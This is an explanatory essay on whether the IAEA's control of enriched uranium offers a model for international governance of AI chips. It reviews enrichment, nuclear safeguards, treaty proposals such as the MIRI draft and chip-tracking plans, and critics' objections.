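# Highly enriched uranium and AI compute: how far the nuclear comparison can guide international governance of AI

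## Background: enriched uranium, AI chips and nuclear safeguards

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium are the two materials from which states make nuclear weapons. Both are hard to produce, and nearly every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what it does with its nuclear material. Developers of large artificial intelligence (AI) systems also depend on something hard to produce. They use tens of thousands of specialised computer chips, which few companies can make. "Compute" usually refers to these chips and the computing power they supply. Some researchers and AI companies have proposed that an international agreement on AI should track compute much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Others think the comparison is misleading.

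### How uranium becomes bomb material

Natural uranium is almost entirely a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ slightly in weight. About 99.3 per cent of it is U-238 and 0.7 per cent is U-235. When a free neutron strikes a U-235 nucleus, the nucleus readily splits, releasing a great deal of energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other U-235 nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor keeps this reaction at a steady rate, while in a bomb it grows uncontrollably. U-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, so natural uranium will not explode.

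To make a bomb, or fuel for most reactors, engineers have to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of U-235. Before enrichment, mining companies either dig out the ore or dissolve the uranium underground and pump up the solution. The second method accounted for around 58 per cent of world production in 2020, according to the IAEA. The companies refine the uranium into yellowcake, a powder of concentrated uranium oxide. A conversion plant then turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature, and sends it to the enrichment plant.

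U-235 and U-238 are hard to separate because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Enrichment plants instead use the difference in their weight, which is only about one per cent. All commercial plants now running do this with gas centrifuges. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), by the physicist John Holdren, describes a rotor that spins the gas inside a tall cylinder at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules, which contain U-238, drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in U-235. Because one machine achieves so little, operators connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade, in which each machine passes its richer gas forward to the next and its poorer gas back to the one before.

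Enrichment consumes a lot of uranium. Each kilogram of product requires (*p* − *t*) / (*f* − *t*) kilograms of feed, where *p*, *f* and *t* are the shares of U-235 in the product, the feed and the waste. Holdren assumes that the feed is natural uranium and that the waste still contains 0.3 per cent U-235. On those assumptions, a kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent takes just under 12 kilograms of natural uranium, and a kilogram of bomb material enriched to 93 per cent takes about 232.

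The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines low-enriched uranium (LEU) as uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent U-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. Nearly all commercial reactors run on LEU of between 3 and 5 per cent, according to the US Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), while HEU is used mainly in warship and submarine reactors, nuclear weapons and some research reactors. A uranium bomb becomes possible in theory at roughly 20 per cent, but it would need an impractically large mass of material. Weapon designers prefer uranium above 90 per cent because a bomb then needs far less of it. Holdren's round numbers are about 25 kilograms for an efficient implosion design and 50 for the cruder gun type, which fires one piece of uranium into another.

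In its planning, the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of U-235 contained in HEU as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into finished metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built the necessary plants and tested the rest of the device. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for HEU metal and 3 to 12 months for LEU, which must first be enriched further.

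*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes obtaining weapon-usable material as the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and design and assembly as relatively simple by comparison. A lack of ore is not what makes this step hard, since more than a dozen countries produce uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide* to the fuel cycle, although mines in Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia supply about two thirds of it. Enrichment is much more concentrated. Four operators, from Russia, western Europe and China, had almost all of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The association, which represents the industry, attributes the small number of suppliers to the cost of the plants and their strategic sensitivity.

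Operators can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make bomb material instead. Holdren calculates that fuelling one large power reactor takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges running all year. The same machines could enrich enough uranium for about 15 gun-type bombs a year, or roughly twice as many implosion bombs. Enriching uranium to 5 per cent takes about 70 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. A country with a large civil enrichment plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than its fuel-grade product suggests, and governments worry about such plants far more than about mines.

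Plutonium offers a second route. When U-238 in a reactor captures a neutron, it changes over hours and days into plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction just as U-235 can. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a state can produce plutonium without enriching uranium. The plutonium comes out mixed into the spent fuel, so the state needs a reprocessing plant to separate it from the uranium and radioactive debris. Holdren judges reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. The IAEA's significant quantity is smaller for plutonium, at 8 kilograms. Specialists use "fissile material" to mean HEU, separated plutonium and the few other substances that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

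### What AI chips are for

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. To answer a question, a chatbot turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, repeating this through many layers to predict the next fragment of text. It then repeats the whole process for each fragment that follows. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are a huge number of steps, and many of them can happen at the same time.

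An AI chip is a processor that performs thousands of similar calculations at the same time, whereas the main processor in a laptop is good at getting through varied instructions one after another. The design comes from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers developed to draw images on screens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the modern period of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. Proposals for international control concern the expensive chips that companies install in data centres. Most leave out gaming cards, although these are closely related.

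Training sets the network's weights. They start out more or less random, so the network's predictions are useless at first. The developer feeds it an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and measures how far off the prediction is. Software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this over a vast body of text produces a network that predicts well and can therefore write and program. Developers usually follow this with further rounds of training to make the model more useful. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that those rounds typically took much less compute than the first.

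Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has this file can run the model without paying to train it again.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of a leading model might need only a few dozen. But companies run many copies at once to produce billions of answers, and by the same account inference already used more of the world's AI compute than training did.

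The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that has a decimal point. The total depends mainly on how many weights the model has and on how much data the developer puts through it. (Chip makers also quote speeds in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to mix up. One is like the length of a journey and the other like the speed of the car.)

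The largest training runs need so many chips because a single chip would take far too long to finish them. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the US government of training runs above 10^26 operations. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model that had reached that threshold. A leading chip of that period had a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years to finish a run of that size. Twenty thousand chips, sharing the work perfectly and never pausing, would finish in about two months. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real run would take longer or need more chips.

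The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, since each holds only part of the calculation. They need very fast connections to do this, so developers normally put them close together in data centres. Sastry and colleagues described the machines of early 2024 as tens of thousands of linked chips in buildings the size of several football fields. Amazon's cloud business had announced one with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Chips became cheaper much more slowly, and developers made up the difference by buying more of them.

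Developing a model also requires data, algorithms (the methods that tell the chips what to calculate) and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make more. Chips, however, are physical objects that an official can count, and while one company is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. These properties first led people to compare chips with uranium.

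### The system that controls nuclear material

The legal foundation for nuclear safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. According to the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 191 states have joined. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They undertake not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, and they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it, also have nuclear weapons.

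The IAEA, which carries out inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, was founded in 1957, before the treaty existed, and is based in Vienna. It has always had two jobs that are slightly in tension. Its statute directs it to spread the benefits of atomic energy around the world and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes safeguards as the technical measures the agency uses to verify that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. In outline, a state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration against what they find. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access so that they can look for undeclared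 activities.

Countries that sell nuclear technology separately control exports through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 participating governments. The group was formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that a buyer could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members keep a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment, so named because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The group's guidelines are not binding under international law, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

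Nuclear safeguards depend on the fact that a government cannot build a bomb without HEU or plutonium, however much its scientists know. Baker points out that both materials are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. The largest AI models also need a physical input, AI chips, which at present are shipped in crates and fill very large buildings. Can an international agreement on AI rely on tracking chips, as the nuclear one relies on tracking fissile material?

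## The case that AI compute can be controlled as enriched uranium is

People who think AI compute can be controlled like enriched uranium argue that developers need a great deal of it to build the most capable AI systems, that they cannot easily hide it, that officials can count it, and that very few companies can make the chips that supply it. If all four claims are true, a small group of governments could decide who builds the most powerful systems and on what terms, much as control over fissile material has let governments limit who builds bombs.

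### Why chips look controllable

Support for the first claim comes largely from "scaling laws", formulas that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs. They describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers add weights, data and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that developers kept buying more compute because it reliably gave them better models. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, had plenty of compute of their own or large grants from someone who did. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists "compute is necessary" first among the technical arguments for checking on developers through their hardware.

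Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. A data centre for training leading models costs up to several billion dollars, and its owner needs permits and a very large supply of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, and most of the large ones held general-purpose computers rather than AI chips. Inspectors could therefore start with a fairly short list of sites.

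Chips are easy to count and measure. Each model of chip has a known speed, memory and connection rate, so anyone who knows how many chips a site holds can work out the largest training run it could finish in a month. A treaty can therefore set numerical limits. It could hardly do that for the skill of a country's researchers, which also matters, because nobody knows how to measure it well.

Supporters find the fourth claim, that a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips, the most striking. In early 2024 Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors sold for data centres, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on machines that print extremely fine circuit patterns with ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML made. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues note, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each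 of the dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses) that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers the nuclear comparison better than many people think. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025), he argues that chips should be much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies because there is only one TSMC and one ASML.

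Sastry and colleagues think that punishing harmful uses of AI, as governments do with most products, would come too late to prevent the worst dangers. Running a trained model takes relatively few chips, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially stolen ones. A model that helped someone design a dangerous virus could also do enormous harm even if few people used it. They conclude that governments need some control over development, and that compute is the most feasible input to monitor. Whoever holds a chip can deny others its use by disconnecting it, but ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

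### What a chip corresponds to

People have matched the chip to different stages of the nuclear process, so the comparison is more complicated than the phrase "chips are like enriched uranium" suggests.

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the stages of AI development to those of uranium production. The raw materials for chips correspond to uranium ore, the chips to yellowcake, training to enrichment, and the trained model to low-enriched or highly enriched uranium, depending on whether its abilities fall below or above a chosen level. The processes in both fields are slow, difficult and expensive, and officials could in principle monitor each of them. People can use the products of both for good or harm.

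In a footnote to the same appendix, Sastry and colleagues correct this picture, suggesting that an individual chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. Yellowcake passes through the plant and its uranium ends up in the product, whereas a chip processes data and is still there when training ends.

Political proposals often use a simpler version of the comparison, which treats the chip itself as the equivalent of enriched uranium. The choice of version affects what a treaty would have to control.

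| If an AI chip is like | a data centre is like | and a trained model is like | officials mainly need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellowcake | an enrichment plant | enriched uranium | where each chip goes after it leaves the factory |
| a centrifuge | an enrichment plant | enriched uranium | how many chips a site has and what it does with them |
| enriched uranium | a store of bomb material | a weapon | who holds the chips |

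Inspectors can account for yellowcake by comparing how much enters a plant with how much leaves it, because the plant uses it up. Training doesn't use up chips, so a chip that trained one model in March can train another in April. With a perfect register of chips, inspectors could work out how much training a company could do, but not how much it had done.

Centrifuges raise this difficulty too, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors therefore have to check what a plant produces as well as count its centrifuges. At a data centre they would have to check what the chips were calculating, which would be much more intrusive for a company or an army. If chips are compared to centrifuges, the trained model is the dangerous product, equivalent to HEU, and a government would have to protect the model weights as well as the chips.

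Capacity is also a worry in itself. Specialists in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to new states pay close attention to a country's "breakout time", the shortest time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This depends mainly on enrichment capacity. For AI, the equivalent would be the time a country needed to train a forbidden model after deciding to break the rules. A country with a great many chips could do it quickly, even if it had used them all lawfully until then.

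If AI chips are like enriched uranium, the main danger is possession. A state with enough HEU metal could make it into bomb parts in days, so the priority is to keep it from anyone who might misuse it. For chips, the same approach would favour export licences, tracking and action against smugglers, and officials could worry less about what approved owners compute.

Sastry and colleagues call their analogy imperfect but encouraging. They note that few states have nuclear weapons, that no terrorist has used one in nearly 80 years, and that many countries have benefited from nuclear power. They give some of the credit to export controls, inspections, serial numbers, remote monitoring and careful accounting, and treat this record as proof that institutions can govern a dangerous and widely wanted technology across the world.

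Sastry and colleagues also list several ways in which the analogy fails. A capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium, which has only a few. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors that find uranium. The nuclear system developed piecemeal over decades, usually after a crisis. They also see no obvious nuclear parallel to the publication of model weights, which lets people with moderate expertise skip the expensive training. They see this last point as a reason to set up controls early, before such weights are widely available.

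Chips may even be easier to control than uranium. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes large amounts of computation as scarce, expensive and hard to produce, "like enriched uranium". Aguirre considers AI chips far more manageable than uranium because manufacturers can build security mechanisms into them.

### An inspectorate for superintelligence

The best-known early proposal came from an AI developer, OpenAI. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build future systems that would outperform experts in most fields. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether the systems met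 safety standards, and restrict how widely a company released them.

The plan used compute to find the projects. The three authors thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", and this gave them some hope that the plan was practicable. They suggested that companies begin by adopting parts of it voluntarily and that individual countries follow. Work below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The agency would concentrate on risks to human survival and leave national governments to decide questions such as what an AI system may say.

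OpenAI's leaders wanted inspectors to supervise a technology that companies would go on developing, which is closer to how the IAEA treats nuclear power than to how it treats bombs. They wrote that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Their short statement does not discuss who would join or what would happen to a government that refused to let the inspectors in.

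### Chips as fissile material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a policy of compute security, which aims to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give two reasons for the parallel. Making chips, like enriching uranium, takes intricate manufacturing and great resources, and the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, as the quantity of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. For the second reason, they cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests.

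Their main concern here is with terrorists and rogue states, since they expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems too dangerous. They therefore propose measures to keep track of who holds the chips. A seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any transfers the buyer intends to make. Companies with a good record could be exempt, provided they told the authorities whenever they resold or moved a chip. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from cameras that reveal any tampering. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, officials would watch its disposal to keep it off the black market.

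The plan also relies on chips being programmable. Changes to firmware, the basic software closest to the hardware, could let a chip estimate its position from the time signals take to reach it from several known places. The estimate would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in. A chip in the wrong country could switch itself off. Chips could also need a new electronic permit at regular intervals to keep working, or refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved list, which would make it hard to assemble a secret cluster from stolen parts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect these locks to be perfect, but want them to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work.

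Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue that rivals might cooperate out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure poorly guarded weapons and uranium in Russia through the Nunn–Lugar programme, because stolen uranium would have endangered Americans too. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that if the United States began treating its chips like fissile material, China might have the same reason to guard its own.

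### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. People could keep using existing AI systems.

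The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The draft models the council on the board that governs the IAEA. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either country could veto its decisions. Every other state could join. Members could keep and make AI chips under supervision, while outsiders could not normally buy them. Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories, is an awkward case because many governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft notes that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

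The central ban is on training runs above a fixed number of operations. In a band below that limit, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below that band would need no approval. Scher and colleagues' precedent for a numerical cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The draft also bans some research into better algorithms, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which would gradually make a compute limit ineffective.

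To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Each member would have 120 days to locate every cluster above a small size and bring it into a site declared to the technical body. The member would also hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored building and use them over the internet, as cloud computing customers do.

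This part owes less to the IAEA than to arms limitation, in which states that already have a weapon agree to cap or reduce their stocks. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their long-range nuclear weapons were and accepted hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The treaty also forbade them to keep intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, where an inspector might mistake one kind of rocket for another. Scher and colleagues cite that rule when they ask members to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can. Gathering the chips is also meant to make it easier for other countries to disable them if a member tried to break out.

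New chips would be supervised from manufacture until they were installed in a declared data centre, and a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This is modelled on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that joined, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could produce chips for many years. Sales of such equipment, even between members, would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which could also cap the number of chips the world made each year.

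At the declared sites, inspectors would check continuously that nobody was using the chips for banned training. If they could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues liken this to IAEA safeguards on civil reactors. Mauricio Baker had already worked out how such inspections might be applied to AI.

The draft goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by making members promise to help stop other countries from building superintelligence, or at least not to obstruct the effort. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has held down the number of nuclear states even though four countries outside it now have the bomb. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so they think an AI treaty with a few failures would be worthless. In November 2025 they judged that their scheme would be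 technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also judged that the political will did not yet exist.

### Controlling the factories

Some people would focus controls on chip manufacturing. *Bring "Ban faster SIMD semiconductors" into the Overton window*, an early version of this proposal, appeared in February 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. It called SIMD chips, which include GPUs and apply one instruction to many numbers at the same time, "the enriched uranium of AI". It argued that governments can regulate chip factories more effectively than research, without doing much damage to other industries. The chip factory corresponds to an enrichment plant if chips are compared to enriched uranium, and to a centrifuge factory if they are compared to centrifuges, but either comparison leads to controls on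 the same few buildings.

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger took this argument to its conclusion in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, which proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. Krueger argues that because progress in AI has relied on enormous investment in hardware, removing the hardware would stop the dangerous work without anyone having to watch what people do on their computers. Krueger therefore objects when people present the choice, as they often do, as one between a government that spies on everybody and a world in which terrorists can use AI to make biological weapons.

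Scher and colleagues considered eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them. They accept that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to make a superintelligence, which would give others ample time to react. If the chips remained, it might need very little time. They still chose to allow both chips and factories, because they believe inspectors can keep track of them and because closing everything would also destroy the useful things that existing AI does. How much of the industry would have to close therefore depends on how much one trusts the inspectors.

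The AI Futures Project published a milder plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In this detailed scenario, which the project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would all have to register and accept inspection. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and software in the data centres would eventually let either government halt the work there.

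Critics called AI chip regulation a global surveillance state. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the United States already regulates the makers and sellers of addictive medicines in much the same way. Factories that make the sedative Xanax and the pharmacies that buy from them register with the government and submit to inspection, and most people never notice. Alexander thinks AI chips would be easier to regulate than Xanax because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories.

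## The case that the comparison misleads

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence researcher Lauren Kahn think these plans start from the wrong comparison. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, they make three arguments. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no "excludable" input like plutonium or enriched uranium, meaning one that governments can in practice keep others from getting. And its strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. They also think the comparison diverts effort to an "IAEA for AI" and away from rules that governments might actually adopt.

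### Too many uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI is more like electricity. Banks, hospitals and software companies use AI, and so do armies, mostly for work such as sorting intelligence or planning maintenance. Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, but they argue that training more physics PhDs might too, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees as they regulate weapons. This is one of their weaker points, because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, whereas if a model could teach weapon-making, everyone with a copy could learn from it.

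*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States therefore has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. AI has no equivalent step for a country to give up. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Private companies also do most AI development. By Klyman and Piliero's figures, they built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two.

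The lack of a clear line between civilian and military AI also makes inspection harder, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. States accepted inspectors in their nuclear power stations partly because the inspectors would learn little there about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy. But an inspector checking whether an AI system was military might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control, in which any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose secrets that no state wants to share.

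The nuclear line was never as clear as this contrast suggests. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers negotiated it over many years and settled on the instruments that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones. AI's lack of an obvious line today doesn't prove that governments could never agree on one. They would have much less to work with, though, because nuclear negotiators could at least discuss a specific enrichment percentage.

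Controlling general-purpose chips could also require governments to monitor people at home. A writer who publishes as thedavidsj, and who reports having played a leading part in advising the US government on chip export controls, makes this argument in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure that it goes only into electricity without monitoring the people and businesses on the grid. With AI, the chip itself is the general-purpose technology, so officials would have to monitor its users. thedavidsj spent many months looking for a technical method that would identify only the very risky computations and keep everyone else's private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

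Scott Alexander answers part of this with a comparison to the regulation of Xanax, and adds that phones and laptops would be exempt. The United States already makes AI chip makers check who their customers are, under rules the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell some chips to China, and few people noticed. How intrusive a scheme is therefore depends on what officials need to find out. They can learn where the chips are, and even who is training very large models, by inspecting a small number of companies. To stop dangerous uses of existing models, they would have to examine what ordinary customers were asking for.

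thedavidsj has a second worry, which the Xanax comparison doesn't meet. Whoever ran such a system would control a resource on which whole economies depended, and might use it to stay in power for good. Control over sedatives gives nobody that kind of power. Alexander replies that an unregulated race could also end with one company or government in charge, and that *AI 2040* tries to prevent this by sharing chips and research among several countries. But Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could pass the parts of the plan that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it.

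### What an export cartel needs

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", in which supplier countries agree to sell these materials for power stations and to refuse anyone who seems to want a weapon. The Nuclear Suppliers Group fits this description well. Although India's nuclear test prompted its formation, Vaynman and Volpe write that its members were concerned first with competing on fair terms as exporters and only later with the spread of weapons.

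A country that the cartel refuses can buy from someone outside the cartel, make the product itself, or find a way to do without it. The cartel has power only if all three are very difficult. A state that wants nuclear weapons can't do without fissile material, since every bomb needs it. According to Horowitz and Kahn, all three options are open to some extent in AI. Smugglers sell restricted chips, Chinese companies are learning to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the chips a developer already has. Refusing to sell also makes each option more rewarding, since a company that invents a substitute now has customers for it.

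Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls give the controlling country some time before its competitors catch up, and that it then has to decide how to use that time, for example to extend its technical lead or win more of the market. They don't think the controls can stop the technology from spreading entirely. If models that anyone can download are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, states will also have less reason to collect the restricted chips.

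Part of this contrast is overstated. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the success of nuclear controls to finite raw materials found in few places, but uranium ore is fairly easy to obtain, and enrichment is the hard part. Enrichment is an industrial skill, like chip-making, and Pakistan and North Korea both acquired it, so a nuclear cartel also loses exclusive control of its technology over several decades.

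The main difference is how quickly the amount of compute needed for a given AI task falls. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, imagines that engineers keep finding ways to make a bomb from less uranium, at lower enrichment. At first, governments could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become steadily more invasive and less effective. Nuclear engineering didn't develop this way, but Toner observes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

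Toner's argument applies to controls that try to keep a fixed ability, such as help with making smallpox, away from everyone indefinitely. Toner explicitly exempts controls on the largest systems of the day, whose cost has kept rising, and thinks export controls could realistically limit how many developers build them. Klyman and Piliero also accept that governments can control compute, and that the United States and China have more than two thirds of it. They think control fails once people can copy a finished model. Horowitz and Kahn therefore go further than some other critics of the comparison would when they say flatly that AI has no excludable input.

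### By degrees or all at once

The third argument is that nuclear weapons and AI give a country different kinds of advantage. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, which aimed to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. With machine guns, aircraft carriers and electricity, a country gained an advantage by having more or better technology than its rivals. Horowitz and Kahn put AI in this second group.

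North Korea shows how sharp the nuclear threshold is. James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the RAND collection, notes that the country has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its bombs make it quite secure against invasion. The thousands of extra warheads the United States has don't change that. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may care more about the prize.

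If AI's value does rise by degrees, an AI treaty would lack the nuclear treaty's clear goal of keeping countries below a threshold. Any limit on AI would require each member to give up some advantage, and none could identify the moment when a rival became dangerous.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead. Writers on AI strategy call such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists some ways believers in this advantage expect it to arise, including new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that leave a rival unable to retaliate. The paper quotes the analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, also treats a superintelligent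 "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems as a real possibility.

Horowitz and Kahn answer that superintelligence is an ambiguous and unproven idea, and that AI is already valuable without it. Both points are true, but they do little to weaken the proposals Horowitz and Kahn oppose. OpenAI's founders wanted an inspectorate for superintelligence, and MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing AI. A supporter of either plan can agree that today's AI brings gradual advantages and still want to stop a superintelligent system whose advantages might not be gradual.

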